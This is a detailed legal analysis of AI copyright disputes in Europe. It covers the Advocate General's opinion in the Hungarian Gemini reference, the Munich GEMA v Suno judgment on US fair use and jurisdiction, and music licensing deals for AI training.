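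The Budapest Regional Court asked the CJEU four questions. Two were whether training involves a reproduction and, if so, whether the text and data mining exception covers it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, the CJEU heard the case on 10 March 2026, the day after the Suno hearing in Munich.

Szpunar advises the CJEU not to answer the training questions. The court helps national courts decide actual disputes, and he considers these questions hypothetical. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he gives two reasons: nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so it would not infringe the publisher's right even if Google had used the articles.

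Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* described the scope of the exception as "the billion-euro question" but as having little connection with the facts of the case. The Munich cases would raise it much more directly, because OpenAI and Suno did not dispute that they had trained on the works, and GEMA relies on full copyright in them.

Szpunar discusses training anyway to assist the court, but warns that some of these views are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. He thinks training involves acts of reproduction, which helps GEMA because it contradicts the idea that a model merely learns from works and so does nothing that copyright law regulates. If he is right, a developer always needs permission or an exception. Bonadio (2026) argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded study, that training as such is not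 reproduction because it encodes statistical patterns instead of fixing protected expression.

He next concludes that the TDM exception generally permits the training, which helps developers more than anything else in the opinion. He also finds that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading, because he considers training a special case that does not conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably harm rightsholders.

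Legal scholars disagree about this last point. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, an article on the Hungarian reference, argues that the three-step test rules out applying the exception to generative uses, citing outputs that replace the original works. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that the exceptions themselves do not permit all unlicensed AI development, whatever the test requires.

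The answer depends largely on whether courts count only the harm from the copying itself or also the harm from what is trained on the copy. A copy on a server that only a program reads doesn't reduce a songwriter's income, but a music generator trained on that copy may well do so. GEMA needs courts to count that loss, and its case for this is stronger than a news publisher's because generated songs compete directly with the songs in the training data. Szpunar's reading is easier to defend if rightsholders can opt out in practice. The harm is harder to call reasonable if a songwriter has no workable way to attach a reservation to songs on other people's websites.

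The limits that Szpunar places on the exception help GEMA, especially against Suno. By Rijo's account, he also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles on freely accessible websites implicitly allow chatbots to reuse them. Suno could therefore hardly argue that songwriters agree to AI training when their songs appear on YouTube.

The opinion also addresses whether EU copyright law can protect works against training outside the EU and whether a trained model is itself a reproduction. Both issues matter more to the Munich cases than to Google's, but the CJEU will rule on neither if it follows Szpunar's advice on admissibility. A ruling that a model can be a copy would support the Munich court's bans on storing the songs and lyrics, while the opposite ruling would remove the basis for them. But an answer in the Hungarian case might not apply to the German ones. The Budapest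 court described Gemini as a system that does not store copies of the data it collects, according to an English text of the reference published by IE-Forum, whereas the Munich court found that ChatGPT's and Suno's models do contain the works.

Szpunar's general rule on training does not necessarily conflict with the Munich judgments either. A court could accept that the exception normally permits training and still hold that it does not cover a lyric stored in the model. GEMA would then keep its two victories but lose the broader argument that every developer needs a licence for training.

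### What Szpunar's views on chatbot answers could mean for songs

Szpunar wants the CJEU to concentrate on Gemini's answers. Gemini answers questions about the news by retrieving current web pages and writing its reply from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. GEMA's evidence against ChatGPT came from answers generated without web search, but the same questions arise about what an answer may copy and who is responsible for it.

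According to the CJEU press release, Szpunar distinguishes the facts in an article, which anyone may repeat, from its particular form of expression. A chatbot's answer may infringe the publisher's right if it reuses that expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. As a rule, the provider makes an article available to the public when the article's expression appears "systematically" in answers to relevant questions.

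The word "systematically" in Szpunar's standard could matter in Munich. ChatGPT returned recognisable lyrics in response to simple questions, which seems to meet this standard. Suno's case is less clear, because GEMA did not show how often its prompts produced a match. Suno can now argue that an occasional match should not be enough even for the general right of communication to the public, on which the Munich court relied. The argument would not help Suno with the copy in the model, and it relies on a standard that Szpunar developed for press publishers, not songwriters.

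His view of responsibility is closer to the Munich court's. He would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken suitable measures to prevent that use credibly and effectively. Suno and OpenAI therefore could not simply blame the user who typed the prompt. But a developer with a good filter would have a better defence than in Munich, where Suno's control over the model was enough to make it directly responsible.

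Some of the caution about the Hungarian case concerns the licensing market that GEMA wants to build. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, by a group of copyright scholars, warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mainly non-European multinationals offer AI as a service. It argues that this would not settle whether creators consent or how they share the revenue. GEMA can partly answer the concerns about consent and revenue, since it has a mandate from its members and long experience of distributing money. Its answer on competition is weaker, because the cost of negotiating with every other rightsholder, including the owners of the recordings, favours large companies whatever GEMA charges.

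## Whether a German court can judge training done in the United States

The songwriters behind "Forever Young" own a separate copyright in the song in each country that protects it, including Germany and the United States. Each copyright applies only to what people do in that country, a principle lawyers call territoriality. Suno copied the songs for training entirely in the United States, so only the US copyrights could forbid that copying. When GEMA added a claim over that copying to its lawsuit in October 2025, it was asking judges in Munich to apply American law.

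In such a case, a court must decide whether it may hear the claim and which country's law applies. The choice of law caused little dispute. Under Article 8 of the EU's Rome II Regulation, a court applies the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, even if that country is outside the EU. Both sides argued under US law. The EU's text and data mining exception was therefore irrelevant to the claim, as was the Advocate General's discussion of whether EU copyright law can apply to training outside the EU.

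German law still governed whether GEMA holds the rights to the songs, because that depends on its contracts with the authors. Suno suspected that GEMA had passed its US rights to the Harry Fox Agency, an American licensing agency. LG München I dismissed this as speculation.

### How a rule on local venue came to cover American training

Germany has no written rules on when its courts may hear cases against defendants from outside the EU. Lutzi (2026), in *Muscles from Munich?*, explains that German courts fill this gap with their rules on local venue. If such a rule allows a lawsuit to be brought in Munich, it also gives German courts jurisdiction over the case. Lawyers call this "double functionality".

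GEMA relied on section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act. Under its first paragraph, a collecting society suing over rights it administers must go to the court where the infringement took place or where the infringer is based. If the society would have to sue the same infringer in several places, the second paragraph lets it bring all its claims before any one of those courts.

The Munich court had jurisdiction under the first paragraph over what Suno did in Germany, because Suno offers its service throughout the country, including in Munich. Suno did not contest this jurisdiction. The court held that the second paragraph allowed GEMA to add the claim over the American training because that claim was against the same infringer.

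Suno objected that the rule was meant only to allocate cases within Germany. The rule's history gives this some support. According to the legislative materials from 1962, courts in Berlin had been letting the collecting society sue concert organisers at its own seat, wherever in Germany the unlicensed music had been played. Legislators thought this unfair to the organisers and moved the cases to the place of the performance. They added the second paragraph for organisers who travel from town to town, so that the society would not have to file a new lawsuit in each town.

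The Munich judges replied that legislators had worded the rule in general terms, and that it requires only one of the infringements to have happened in Germany, not all of them. They also relied on the special position of collecting societies, which German law regulates closely, and cited Lutzi, who had made this argument the day after the hearing. Lutzi called the result a "clearly exorbitant" jurisdiction at the claimant's home, but thought it might be justified because collecting societies must, for instance, offer licences on appropriate terms.

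The court's method is conventional, since German courts read other venue rules in the same way, but the result is less conventional. Legislators wrote the rule to stop a collecting society from suing everyone in its home court, and GEMA can now use it to sue an American company in Munich over copying done in the United States. *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims*, on Transnational Litigation Blog, suggests that this may be the main surprise of the decision.

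Suno also argued that the court's reading breaches international law. The judges answered that international law strictly confines a state to its own territory only when it enforces judgments. A state can regulate or judge conduct abroad only if it has a genuine link to that conduct. The court found this link in the "protective principle", which it had described as covering threats to important interests of the state, but it did not explain why the management of song rights is such an interest. The actual connections with Germany that it listed are more convincing: GEMA is based there, most of the writers are German, and the training in the United States led to the outputs in Germany.

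If a higher court rejects this reading of section 131, GEMA can fall back on section 23 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, which allows lawsuits against a foreign defendant that has property in Germany. Suno argues that section 131 is exclusive and displaces section 23. The Munich court did not have to decide this.

### Why labels and individual songwriters cannot use it

Section 131 covers only claims by collecting societies, so, as Reed Smith (2026) points out, music publishers and record labels cannot rely on it. Universal could sue Suno in Germany over something Suno does there, but it could not use section 131 to add a claim over training in the United States. Neither could Kristina Bach if she sued over "Atemlos durch die Nacht" on her own. They would normally have to bring that claim where Suno is based or where it did the copying, and both places are in the United States.

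A songwriter can still benefit by letting GEMA sue, because GEMA can sue in Germany over training done abroad and its members cannot. This makes GEMA more useful to them. The writers in the Suno case, or people acting for them, signed supplementary agreements between September 2024 and October 2025 that gave GEMA the right to license their music for AI systems. Preiss (2026), in *Suno's German court defeat tests Europe's reach over US AI training*, sees the case as a test of whether collecting societies can become copyright enforcers in the emerging market for AI licences.

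This route is open only if at least one infringement takes place in Germany, as Conventus Law notes. If a company trained in the United States and kept its service out of Germany altogether, GEMA would have no German claim to attach the American one to. The requirement is easier to meet when a company serves German users, because at the jurisdiction stage GEMA only has to allege facts that would amount to an infringement in Munich and does not yet have to prove them.

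### Fair use, factor by factor

Suno had downloaded the songs, converted them into other formats and made back-up copies. US law treats all of these as reproductions, even if nobody ever listens to them. The court left open whether the model's parameters are also a copy under US law, because GEMA had not sued over that. Suno relied on fair use to defend the copies it made for training. Judges weigh four factors together to decide whether a use is fair, and the defendant has the burden of proof.

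**Purpose and character of the use.** In its 2023 decision on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, the US Supreme Court held that judges must examine the particular use in dispute, ask whether its purpose differs from the original's, and weigh the degree of difference against the commercial nature of the use. The Munich judges agreed that training a music generator can in general be "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. But they judged Suno's use by the recordings GEMA had obtained, which closely resembled the six songs and served the same purpose, because people listen to both. The judges gave no weight to Suno's stated aim of learning from the songs rather than reproducing them. The use was also commercial, since anyone who wants more than a few songs a day has to subscribe.

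The Munich court also treated Suno's stream-ripping as bad faith and counted it against the company. It rejected Suno's argument that YouTube's rolling cipher controls only copying, following three American trial courts that had treated the cipher as an access control. American judges disagree on whether bad faith matters to fair use. In 1985 the Supreme Court counted it against a magazine that had used a stolen manuscript, but the judge in *Kadrey v Meta* doubted its importance. The Munich court gave bad faith considerable weight, but said the first fair use factor went against Suno even without it.

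One factor in fair use is the nature of the copied work, and fair use is harder to establish for creative works than for factual ones. Suno compared its copying to Google's scanning of library books. The court replied that Google's search technology worked independently of what the books expressed, while a music model learns from the creative content of songs. The songs' prior publication made no difference, because this factor mainly protects unpublished works.

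Suno copied each song in full. American courts sometimes allow this if the copy stays hidden from the public and is necessary for the purpose, as when a company copied Sega's software to make compatible games. The judges found that Suno met neither condition. Its outputs had made the songs available to the public again, and it had explained why a model needs complete recordings but not why it needed these six songs.

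The second requirement is very demanding. Hardly any developer that trains on millions of songs could show that a particular one was indispensable, so the requirement, taken literally, would count against almost all training on complete works. The judge in *Kadrey* was more generous to Meta and accepted its copying of entire books as reasonably necessary, because language models work better when they are trained on high-quality text.

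**Effect on the market.** GEMA defined the market as music that people listen to through streaming, downloads, radio and television. It expressly excluded the market for training licences, although it wants to build that market. The court held that recordings which closely resemble the songs, and which users can generate for free, can replace the originals. Suno had to prove there was no harm, but it offered little beyond denying the similarity.

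GEMA submitted a post by a Suno investor who had moved most of their listening from a streaming service to Suno. The post suggests that Suno can replace a streaming subscription, but not that anyone has used it to replace "Daddy Cool". The judges asked what would happen if many developers did the same, as the Supreme Court prescribes, and did not require proof of lost sales. They thought the effect would be considerable even if only one prompt in 176 produced a match. This assumes that many users enter the lyrics of existing songs, as does the judges' finding that the outputs reached a public. Suno lost on this factor largely because it had the burden of proof.

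All four factors therefore went against Suno. The court added that its decision would not hold back technology, because not all models memorise their training data and developers can take licences.

### Why *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did not help Suno

Suno relied heavily on two 2025 decisions by federal trial judges in California, both in lawsuits by book authors. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the judge held that training a language model on books Anthropic had bought was fair use. In *Kadrey v Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta, which had taken books from a shadow library. Suno told the Munich court that these were the only two American decisions so far on whether training generative models is fair use, and that both had found such training highly transformative.

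The Munich judges accepted this description but pointed to a difference in the facts. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not claimed that Anthropic's model returned their books to users. If it had, the American judge wrote, "Authors would have a different case". In *Kadrey*, even prompts designed to extract training data produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. GEMA, by contrast, had submitted six recordings that, in the court's view, resembled the originals from beginning to end or in their most important parts.

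| | *Bartz v Anthropic* | *Kadrey v Meta* | *GEMA v Suno* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Books | Books | Six compositions |
| Source of the copies | Bought books; separately, pirated ones for a library | Several sources, including a shadow library | YouTube, by stream-ripping |
| Originals in the outputs | None claimed | At most 50 words and punctuation marks | Recordings substantially similar to the songs |
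| Training | Fair use | Fair use, for lack of evidence of market harm | Not fair use |

The distinction is fair, because both American judges had said that infringing outputs could change the result. The Munich court could therefore rule against Suno without disagreeing with either of them. A California court might well have reached the same conclusion if it had accepted the same facts. But the Munich court established those facts under German rules of evidence. Without hearing a technical expert, it inferred from the outputs that the model had memorised the songs, and then applied US law to that finding. An American court could require Suno to hand over internal documents before trial, which might give either side stronger evidence.

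The two California decisions also help Suno less than their outcomes suggest. The judge in *Kadrey* thought that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works and weaken the incentive to create. He ruled for Meta because these plaintiffs had presented no evidence of such harm. In a footnote, he added that a model is less transformative if its purpose is to produce works like those it was trained on, which describes a music generator much better than a general chatbot.

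In *Bartz*, the judge held that Anthropic had infringed copyright by building a permanent library of pirated books. The parties settled that part of the case, and the court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, eleven days before the Munich judgment. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), the settlement covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, nearly $1.5 billion in total. The ruling on training remains a trial judge's opinion, which other American courts can follow or ignore.

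In late 2026, American courts had still not settled whether training generative AI is fair use. The decision closest to GEMA's case will come from Massachusetts, where record labels are suing Suno over recordings. As of 30 October, the judge had not ruled on fair use, according to PayAuthors. Reed Smith notes that the Munich judgment has no direct effect on that case. The American ruling would not bind the German courts either, but they would have to take it into account, because German judges must apply foreign law as the courts of that country do. If Suno wins, GEMA can reply that the labels never claimed the outputs infringe their rights, so the Massachusetts judge did not have to consider the issue that decided the Munich case.

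### Whether US law requires a licence from GEMA

GEMA claims that AI service providers need its licence even under US copyright law. That is true of Suno and the six songs as long as the judgment stands, but it is too broad as a general statement about AI developers.

The court rejected fair use because the outputs were substantially similar to the songs. A developer whose model learned from "Rasputin" but produced nothing like it might win, since the court also said that training can be transformative. GEMA can cite the judges' statement that model development would not stop if developers had to license the protected works they use. But the judges wrote this to explain why their ruling would not harm the public, and did not rule that all training needs a licence.

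A developer without similar outputs could still lose for other reasons. The judge in *Bartz* thought that downloading pirated copies infringes copyright even if the developer immediately uses them for training and then deletes them. If American courts treat stream-ripping the same way, Suno's copying could be illegal whatever its model generates. GEMA could also argue, as the judge in *Kadrey* favoured, that generated music takes income from songwriters in general, and present evidence of this. The judge in *Bartz* rejected that argument because he required harm to the particular work copied. The Munich court did not need to choose between the two views, so its judgment does not support GEMA on this point.

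Under the court's reasoning, developers also cannot be sure when they download a song whether they are acting legally. Suno copied all its training songs in the same way, but whether copying a particular song was fair use depends partly on what the finished model can output. Developers could reduce the legal risk by testing their models for memorisation, or avoid it by taking a licence. GEMA benefits from this uncertainty even though the court did not adopt its general claim.

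The court derived GEMA's American rights in four of the songs from the supplementary agreements, which the writers had signed specifically for this dispute. A developer could therefore ask whether the standard agreement covers American rights in the rest of GEMA's repertoire.

### Deciding American law without an American expert

A German court has to establish foreign law on its own initiative, and may consult an expert or do its own research. Suno asked for an expert opinion, and Lutzi had expected that the court might first order one if it accepted jurisdiction. The judges refused and relied instead on the US Copyright Act, the decisions both sides had submitted, and the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich.

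The refusal is open to criticism because fair use depends heavily on judgment. The statute lists four factors but gives no rule for weighing them, and two judges in the same federal district, ruling within days of each other, disagreed about pirated copies and competing works. An expert could have told the Munich court how American judges tend to treat a rare infringing output among millions of lawful ones. Suno had argued that such outputs, if they occurred at all, were too isolated to change the character of its training. The court answered only that these infringements were serious and central to the dispute.

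On the other hand, an expert on American law could not have supplied an answer that American courts have not yet given. German judges still have to decide a case when foreign law is unclear, as the court noted. It also relied mainly on Supreme Court decisions and on a point that both California judges had made. Its finding on similarity depended less on unfamiliar law, because it considered the American test much the same as the European one: judges first look for protected elements and then ask how an ordinary listener would hear the two pieces. The refusal of a legal expert seems easier to defend than the refusal of a technical expert on the disputed facts about the model.

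### The ban on training in the United States and its enforcement

According to Conventus Law, the court's ban on copying the six songs for training in the United States has no direct precedent.

Under American law, an injunction is at the judge's discretion. The claimant must show that it suffers irreparable harm, that money would not be enough, that the burdens on the two sides justify an injunction, and that the injunction would not harm the public interest. Suno argued that a German court lacked the basis to apply this standard, and that damages would be enough. The judges replied that they also have to weigh what is fair under German law. They found the harm irreparable because nobody could undo the unlicensed use or predict how often the songs would appear in future outputs.

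The finding that money is not enough is in some tension with GEMA's stated aim from the start, which is a licence fee. The court answered that a licence also settles matters such as duration, territory and type of use. It then cited GEMA's willingness to license in support of the ban, because Suno could avoid the ban's effects by paying.

Suno also argued that there was nothing left to forbid because the training of versions 3.5 and 4 was over. Under American law, a defendant who stops voluntarily must show that it will not start again, and Suno had not done so. It has since retired both models, which removes one of the court's reasons for finding continuing harm but does not commit Suno to never training on "Big in Japan" again. According to Conventus Law, whether the injunction covers later versions is a matter for enforcement.

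GEMA may find it difficult to enforce the ban in the United States. A German court can fine Suno for copying the songs there, and GEMA could collect damages from anything Suno owns in Germany. To reach Suno's American assets, GEMA would need an American court to recognise the judgment, and the Munich judges did not consider whether one would. American courts are generally more willing to enforce foreign judgments for money than foreign orders that forbid conduct in the United States, but this judgment does not yet set an amount of damages. If the court in Massachusetts holds that Suno's training was fair use, an American judge would have little reason to help enforce a German ban on it.

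For now, GEMA has established that it can sue in Germany over its American rights, which is less than the enforcement in the United States that Weigand announced.

GEMA would also have to discover a breach first, which is difficult because developers do not train their models in public. The order to disclose past use could help. American law gives claimants such information through court procedure, whereas German law makes it a substantive right. Combining American substantive law with German procedure would therefore have left GEMA with no right to the information, although either country's law alone would have provided one. The judges filled this gap by applying the German principle of good faith by analogy.

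### Whether developers could escape liability by training abroad

The main practical argument for the court's approach is that a developer could otherwise train abroad, sell the product in Germany, and never answer to a German court for the copying. Reed Smith concludes from the judgment that "offshore training is no safe harbor". Hearing the claims together is also efficient, because the same songs, model and outputs are relevant to all of them.

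This argument is weaker than it first appears when the training took place in the United States. GEMA or its members could have sued Suno there, as the labels did, so training there would not have kept Suno out of court. The Munich court also upheld GEMA's claims over the copy in the model and the outputs in Germany, which do not depend on where the training took place. The claim over training in the United States matters most for a future model that reproduces no songs in Germany, but the fair use defence would also be much stronger for such a model.

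Section 131 also does not prevent developers from choosing a country with weaker copyright law. GEMA could sue in Munich over training in a country that allows anyone to copy music for AI, provided it also alleged an infringement in Germany. But the judges would have to apply the law of the country where the copying took place, and would dismiss the claim over the training. Only legislation could make developers pay for training that is legal where they do it, and Welp wants European lawmakers to close this gap.

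## Whether developers will license from GEMA or deal directly with labels and publishers

In the six weeks after it lost to GEMA, Suno announced licensing deals with the music companies BMG and Believe, but it has announced none with GEMA. By early December 2026, no other developer had publicly taken GEMA's 30 per cent licence either.

### How the music industry received the Suno ruling

Music trade bodies welcomed the judgment on the day it was issued, 31 July 2026. Tom Gray chairs the Ivors Academy, which represents songwriters and composers in the UK and Ireland. He congratulated GEMA on funding the case and told collecting societies everywhere to take note, Music Week reported. He said Europe should not wait for American courts to produce "flawed precedents". Roberto Neri, the academy's chief executive, called on other societies and courts to uphold the same principle.

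The record companies' associations were just as pleased with the ruling, although it concerns compositions and gives labels no claim of their own. Sophie Jones, chief strategy officer of the British association BPI, said the ruling sends a message that nobody can build AI on other people's intellectual property without consent or compensation. The international association IFPI said developers need authorisation from rightsholders and called for "voluntary licensing".

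The Danish collecting society Koda is also suing Suno. Its legal and political director, Nicky Trebbien, called the Munich judgment historic, Nielsen reports in *Historic ruling against Suno for illegal use of music*. Jens Skov Thomsen, head of legal affairs at the Danish Artists' Union, also welcomed the judgment, but pointed out that it does not make all AI training illegal or bring Danish musicians any money, and that it leaves open who may use a recording or imitate a singer's voice.

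The German music site laut.de, in *KI-Urteil* (2026), called the judgment an important interim victory but warned against declaring it a revolution. Suno is one of many companies that train on music, and the songs may remain in existing models and datasets regardless of what a court forbids.

Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* described the ruling as an initial judgment that Suno would almost certainly appeal. The court's reasoning depends on a model retaining a song and reproducing it recognisably, and GEMA has shown this for six songs, so the article goes too far in saying that Suno must in practice stop using GEMA's entire repertoire unless it takes a licence. The article also predicted that the prospect of more European litigation might push Suno towards further deals. Events within two weeks fitted that prediction, but the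 litigation may not have been the cause, since Suno was about to launch a new model and needed licensed music for it anyway.

### What Suno has bought

Warner Music Group, one of the three major record companies that sued Suno in 2024, settled in November 2025. TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership* put the case at $500 million. As part of the deal, Suno bought Songkick, Warner's concert-discovery service. Suno also agreed to retire its older models, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026).

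Warner's artists and songwriters have to opt in before Suno's users can generate music with their voices, names or compositions, according to MusicRadar's *Artists and songwriters will have full control over whether and how their*. That promise covers the model's output and does not clearly let a songwriter keep a composition out of the training data.

BMG, a label and music publisher owned by the German media group Bertelsmann, signed a licensing deal with Suno on 12 August 2026, twelve days after the Munich judgment. The deal covers both recordings and compositions and settles Suno's earlier use of them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG, ahead of launching new music*. BMG represents more than three million songs and recordings, and it expected to merge with Concord, another large rightsholder, by the end of the year. In its press release,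 BMG promises payment to artists and songwriters "who choose to participate". Shulman (2026), in *Announcing a Landmark Global Partnership with BMG*, also mentions new economic opportunities that artists and songwriters can opt in to. Neither statement makes clear whether BMG may license a song for training if its writer has not opted in.

Believe, a French music company, announced its deal with Suno on 8 September. In April it was still blocking distribution of music made with Suno, Axios reported. Suno is now adding music to its v6 models from participating Believe artists and from those who use Believe's distribution service, TuneCore. A distributor's contract with an artist normally covers recordings, so the compositions on those recordings probably need separate permission.

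| | Warner | BMG | Believe | GEMA's licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | 12 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 | On offer since September 2024 |
| Rights | Recordings; also compositions and voices of those who opt in | Recordings and compositions | Music by participating artists | Compositions |
| Models | Suno's new licensed models | Suno's new licensed models | Suno's new licensed models | Any music generator on the German market |
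| Author's consent | Opt-in for use in generated music | Opt-in, scope unclear | Opt-in by artists | Through GEMA membership |
| Price | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 30% of net income, with a minimum |

Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that the agreements give rightsholders a share of revenue, but he would not disclose the terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether GEMA's 30 per cent is above or below the market rate.

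Brody said Suno's partnership with Warner was "a deal about being able to build new products with rightsholders", and that it was wrong to think of it as being about data. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie, for example, already lets fans remix his songs on Suno by changing the lyrics and the production. A product like that needs rights to the recording and the composition, as well as the singer's permission to use his voice, and GEMA can license only the composition.

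GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, listed the same set of rights in slides on American AI deals in March 2026. According to Welp, these deals often create a "walled garden", in which users can generate music on a platform but cannot take it elsewhere. Suno has capped downloads but not blocked them entirely.

All three companies also had some leverage over Suno. Warner was suing it in the United States, BMG had a claim for past use, and Believe could keep Suno's songs off streaming services. This suggests that Suno pays when a rightsholder can hurt its business or help it build something new. GEMA can now hurt its business, at least in Germany and for six songs, if it deposits the security the court requires and enforces the judgment.

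### Why a deal with a label does not replace GEMA's licence

A developer that licenses a recording from Warner still needs permission for the composition. If the songwriter belongs to GEMA, Warner usually cannot give it. GEMA members transfer their rights exclusively under the current authorisation agreement, the *Berechtigungsvertrag* (2025), so writers and publishers can no longer license those rights themselves. The agreement covers recording a work on storage media, copying it there and transmitting it online, as well as new uses that develop out of these. Copying a song onto a server to train a model fits that wording well.

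BMG is also a publisher, so whether a developer can license songs directly from it depends on the song. Complete Music Update explains that publishers probably control the training rights in British and American songs, while collecting societies control them across much of the rest of Europe. BMG can therefore probably let Suno train on the songs of Paul Simon, whom it represents, but probably not on songs it publishes by a German songwriter who has joined GEMA. It also could not settle GEMA's claims for Suno's past use of that songwriter's work.

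Suno may need a licence from GEMA even for the Paul Simon songs once it offers its model in Germany. The Munich court treated that offer as a communication to the public, which is separate from copying a song for training. Collecting societies commonly represent each other's members abroad, so GEMA may hold the German communication right in an American song even if the song's publisher has kept the right to license copying.

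Suno's recent deals thus do not cover GEMA's repertoire, which Suno would find hard to exclude. Suno could leave Universal and Sony out of v6 by not using their recordings, but a GEMA member's composition can appear on any label's recording, including a cover by an American singer. To exclude GEMA's works, Suno would have to check who wrote every song and which society represents each writer.

A publisher could try to close the gap by withdrawing rights from GEMA. Members can exclude particular types of use or countries from their agreement with GEMA by giving six months' notice to the end of a calendar year, or three months for online uses. If generative AI counts as a separate type of use, BMG could withdraw those rights and license its share directly. But a publisher's notice would not end songwriters' own contracts with GEMA. Developers that had already bought a GEMA licence could also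 keep using the withdrawn works until it expired.

A publisher might argue that the standard agreement never gave GEMA the right to license training, since the writers in the Suno case signed supplementary agreements. GEMA relies on its members' transfer of rights for types of use that were unknown when they signed. Members can revoke that transfer only until three months after GEMA announces that it intends to start licensing the new use.

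One clear advantage of direct deals is that songwriters can choose which songs to license. GEMA's members can withdraw a type of use only for all their works together, so a songwriter cannot offer AI developers ninety songs and hold back ten. Their agreement with GEMA lets them refuse the use of a particular song in an advertisement or as a ringtone, but it contains no equivalent veto for AI. One reason may be that removing a song from a trained model is much harder than removing it from an advertisement, but GEMA could still let members exclude songs before training starts.

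### The lawsuits that may push developers to buy

Universal and Sony are the only major record companies still suing Suno. In August 2026, Judge Saylor in Massachusetts refused to let them add 61,026 recordings to their case because this would complicate and delay it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. The labels responded with a second lawsuit over 60,202 recordings.

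The judge expects a ruling on fair use without a trial to settle most of the first case. In March, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World gave 8 January 2027 as the date for the motions for that ruling (*Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back*, 2026). Since the second lawsuit, the parties have proposed moving them to 22 June 2027, the same blog reports. Suno has since asked the judge to pause the second case.

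Suno has strong financial reasons to settle with the labels. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. For 60,202 recordings the maximum is:

60,202 × $150,000 ≈ $9.0 billion

That exceeds the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June. A court is unlikely to award the maximum for every recording, but even a tenth of that total would be three times Suno's annual revenue.

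German law has no such fixed sums. A rightsholder can usually claim the licence fee the infringer should have paid, so a developer that refuses to pay GEMA and later loses may owe roughly what it would have owed anyway, plus interest and legal costs. A developer that expects to win on appeal therefore risks little extra money by waiting, and GEMA's leverage comes mainly from the court's ban rather than from damages.

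Other American cases are more like GEMA's. The music publisher Round Hill sued Suno in August 2026, and publishers, unlike labels, own compositions. A judge has also allowed independent artists to pursue claims about Suno's outputs as well as its stream-ripping, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists proposed class action against Suno*. American courts may have to decide whether Suno's songs copy existing ones, which is not at issue in the major labels' case.

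The Danish collecting society Koda sued Suno in Copenhagen City Court on 4 November 2025. Koda has over 52,000 members, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued again, as Danish CMO Koda accuses company of stealing its*. Its evidence concerns songs including Aqua's "Barbie Girl", MØ's "Final Song" and Laid Back's "Sunshine Reggae". Koda's chief executive, Gorm Arildsen, called Suno's conduct "the greatest music theft in history". The Copenhagen court has not yet decided the case and does not have to follow the Munich ruling. If it reached the same result on different songs, Suno would find it harder to dismiss the German ruling as a misunderstanding of its technology.

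### Who has taken a collecting society's AI licence

GEMA presented its licensing model in September 2024 and offered it to OpenAI the same month. Music Business Worldwide's *GEMA wins landmark ruling against OpenAI over ChatGPT's use of song lyrics* reports that, according to GEMA, OpenAI was unwilling to accept this or any other licensing model.

Klangio, the transcription company that licensed PLAI, is the only AI customer GEMA has named. Its lawyers at SZA called the contract the "first GEMA licence agreement for AI training data". If so, GEMA had sold no training licence in the 22 months since it presented its licensing model. The contract is also not evidence that a developer of a music generator will pay the 30 per cent revenue share. A developer could have signed that licence confidentially, but GEMA would have had good reason to publicise such a deal during its lawsuits.

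STIM, the Swedish society, licensed a music generator earlier. It launched a collective AI licence in September 2025, with the Stockholm start-up Songfox, which lets users create AI songs and covers, as the first licensee. STIM requires licensees to use software from another company, Sureel, that is meant to trace which works influenced an output. If such software proves accurate, it would weaken the case for GEMA's plan to distribute licence money by general indicators of use. STIM's example shows that a small company will take a society's licence for generating music, but it is little evidence of whether a company with Suno's revenue would.

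VG WORT, which represents German writers and journalists, offers a narrower AI licence than GEMA. It covers only use inside companies and excludes providers such as ChatGPT that serve the general public, Staats explains in *Update KI*. Authors and publishers could object to the change in their contracts until the end of November 2024, and VG WORT cannot license the works of those who did. Staats describes GEMA's model as much more far-reaching. GEMA's licence is also harder to sell because its target customers deny that they need one.

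### Objections to the price

A developer that pays GEMA 30 per cent of its net income has permission to use only the compositions. If the record companies asked for the same share for their recordings, rightsholders would receive 60 per cent of that income before the developer paid for computing or staff. Suno already shares revenue under its direct deals.

These shares can also overlap. BMG's deal covers compositions, and GEMA's published terms contain no discount for songs that a developer has licensed from someone else. Suppose publishers have directly licensed 40 per cent of the compositions in a training set. A fee in proportion to the rest would be:

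30% × 0.60 = 18%

At the full rate, the developer would pay GEMA for the whole set and pay the publishers again for part of it. If GEMA, Koda, STIM and SACEM each charged 30 per cent of the same income, they would together claim 120 per cent. Societies usually prevent this by representing each other's members, each in its own country. That works only if GEMA limits its share to a developer's German income, and its published terms do not specify whether it does.

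A developer could also object that its customers pay for more than songs. Users of v6 can change a single line of lyrics with a written instruction, or start a song from a picture or a video. Part of the subscription price covers these features, but GEMA would take its share of the full amount.

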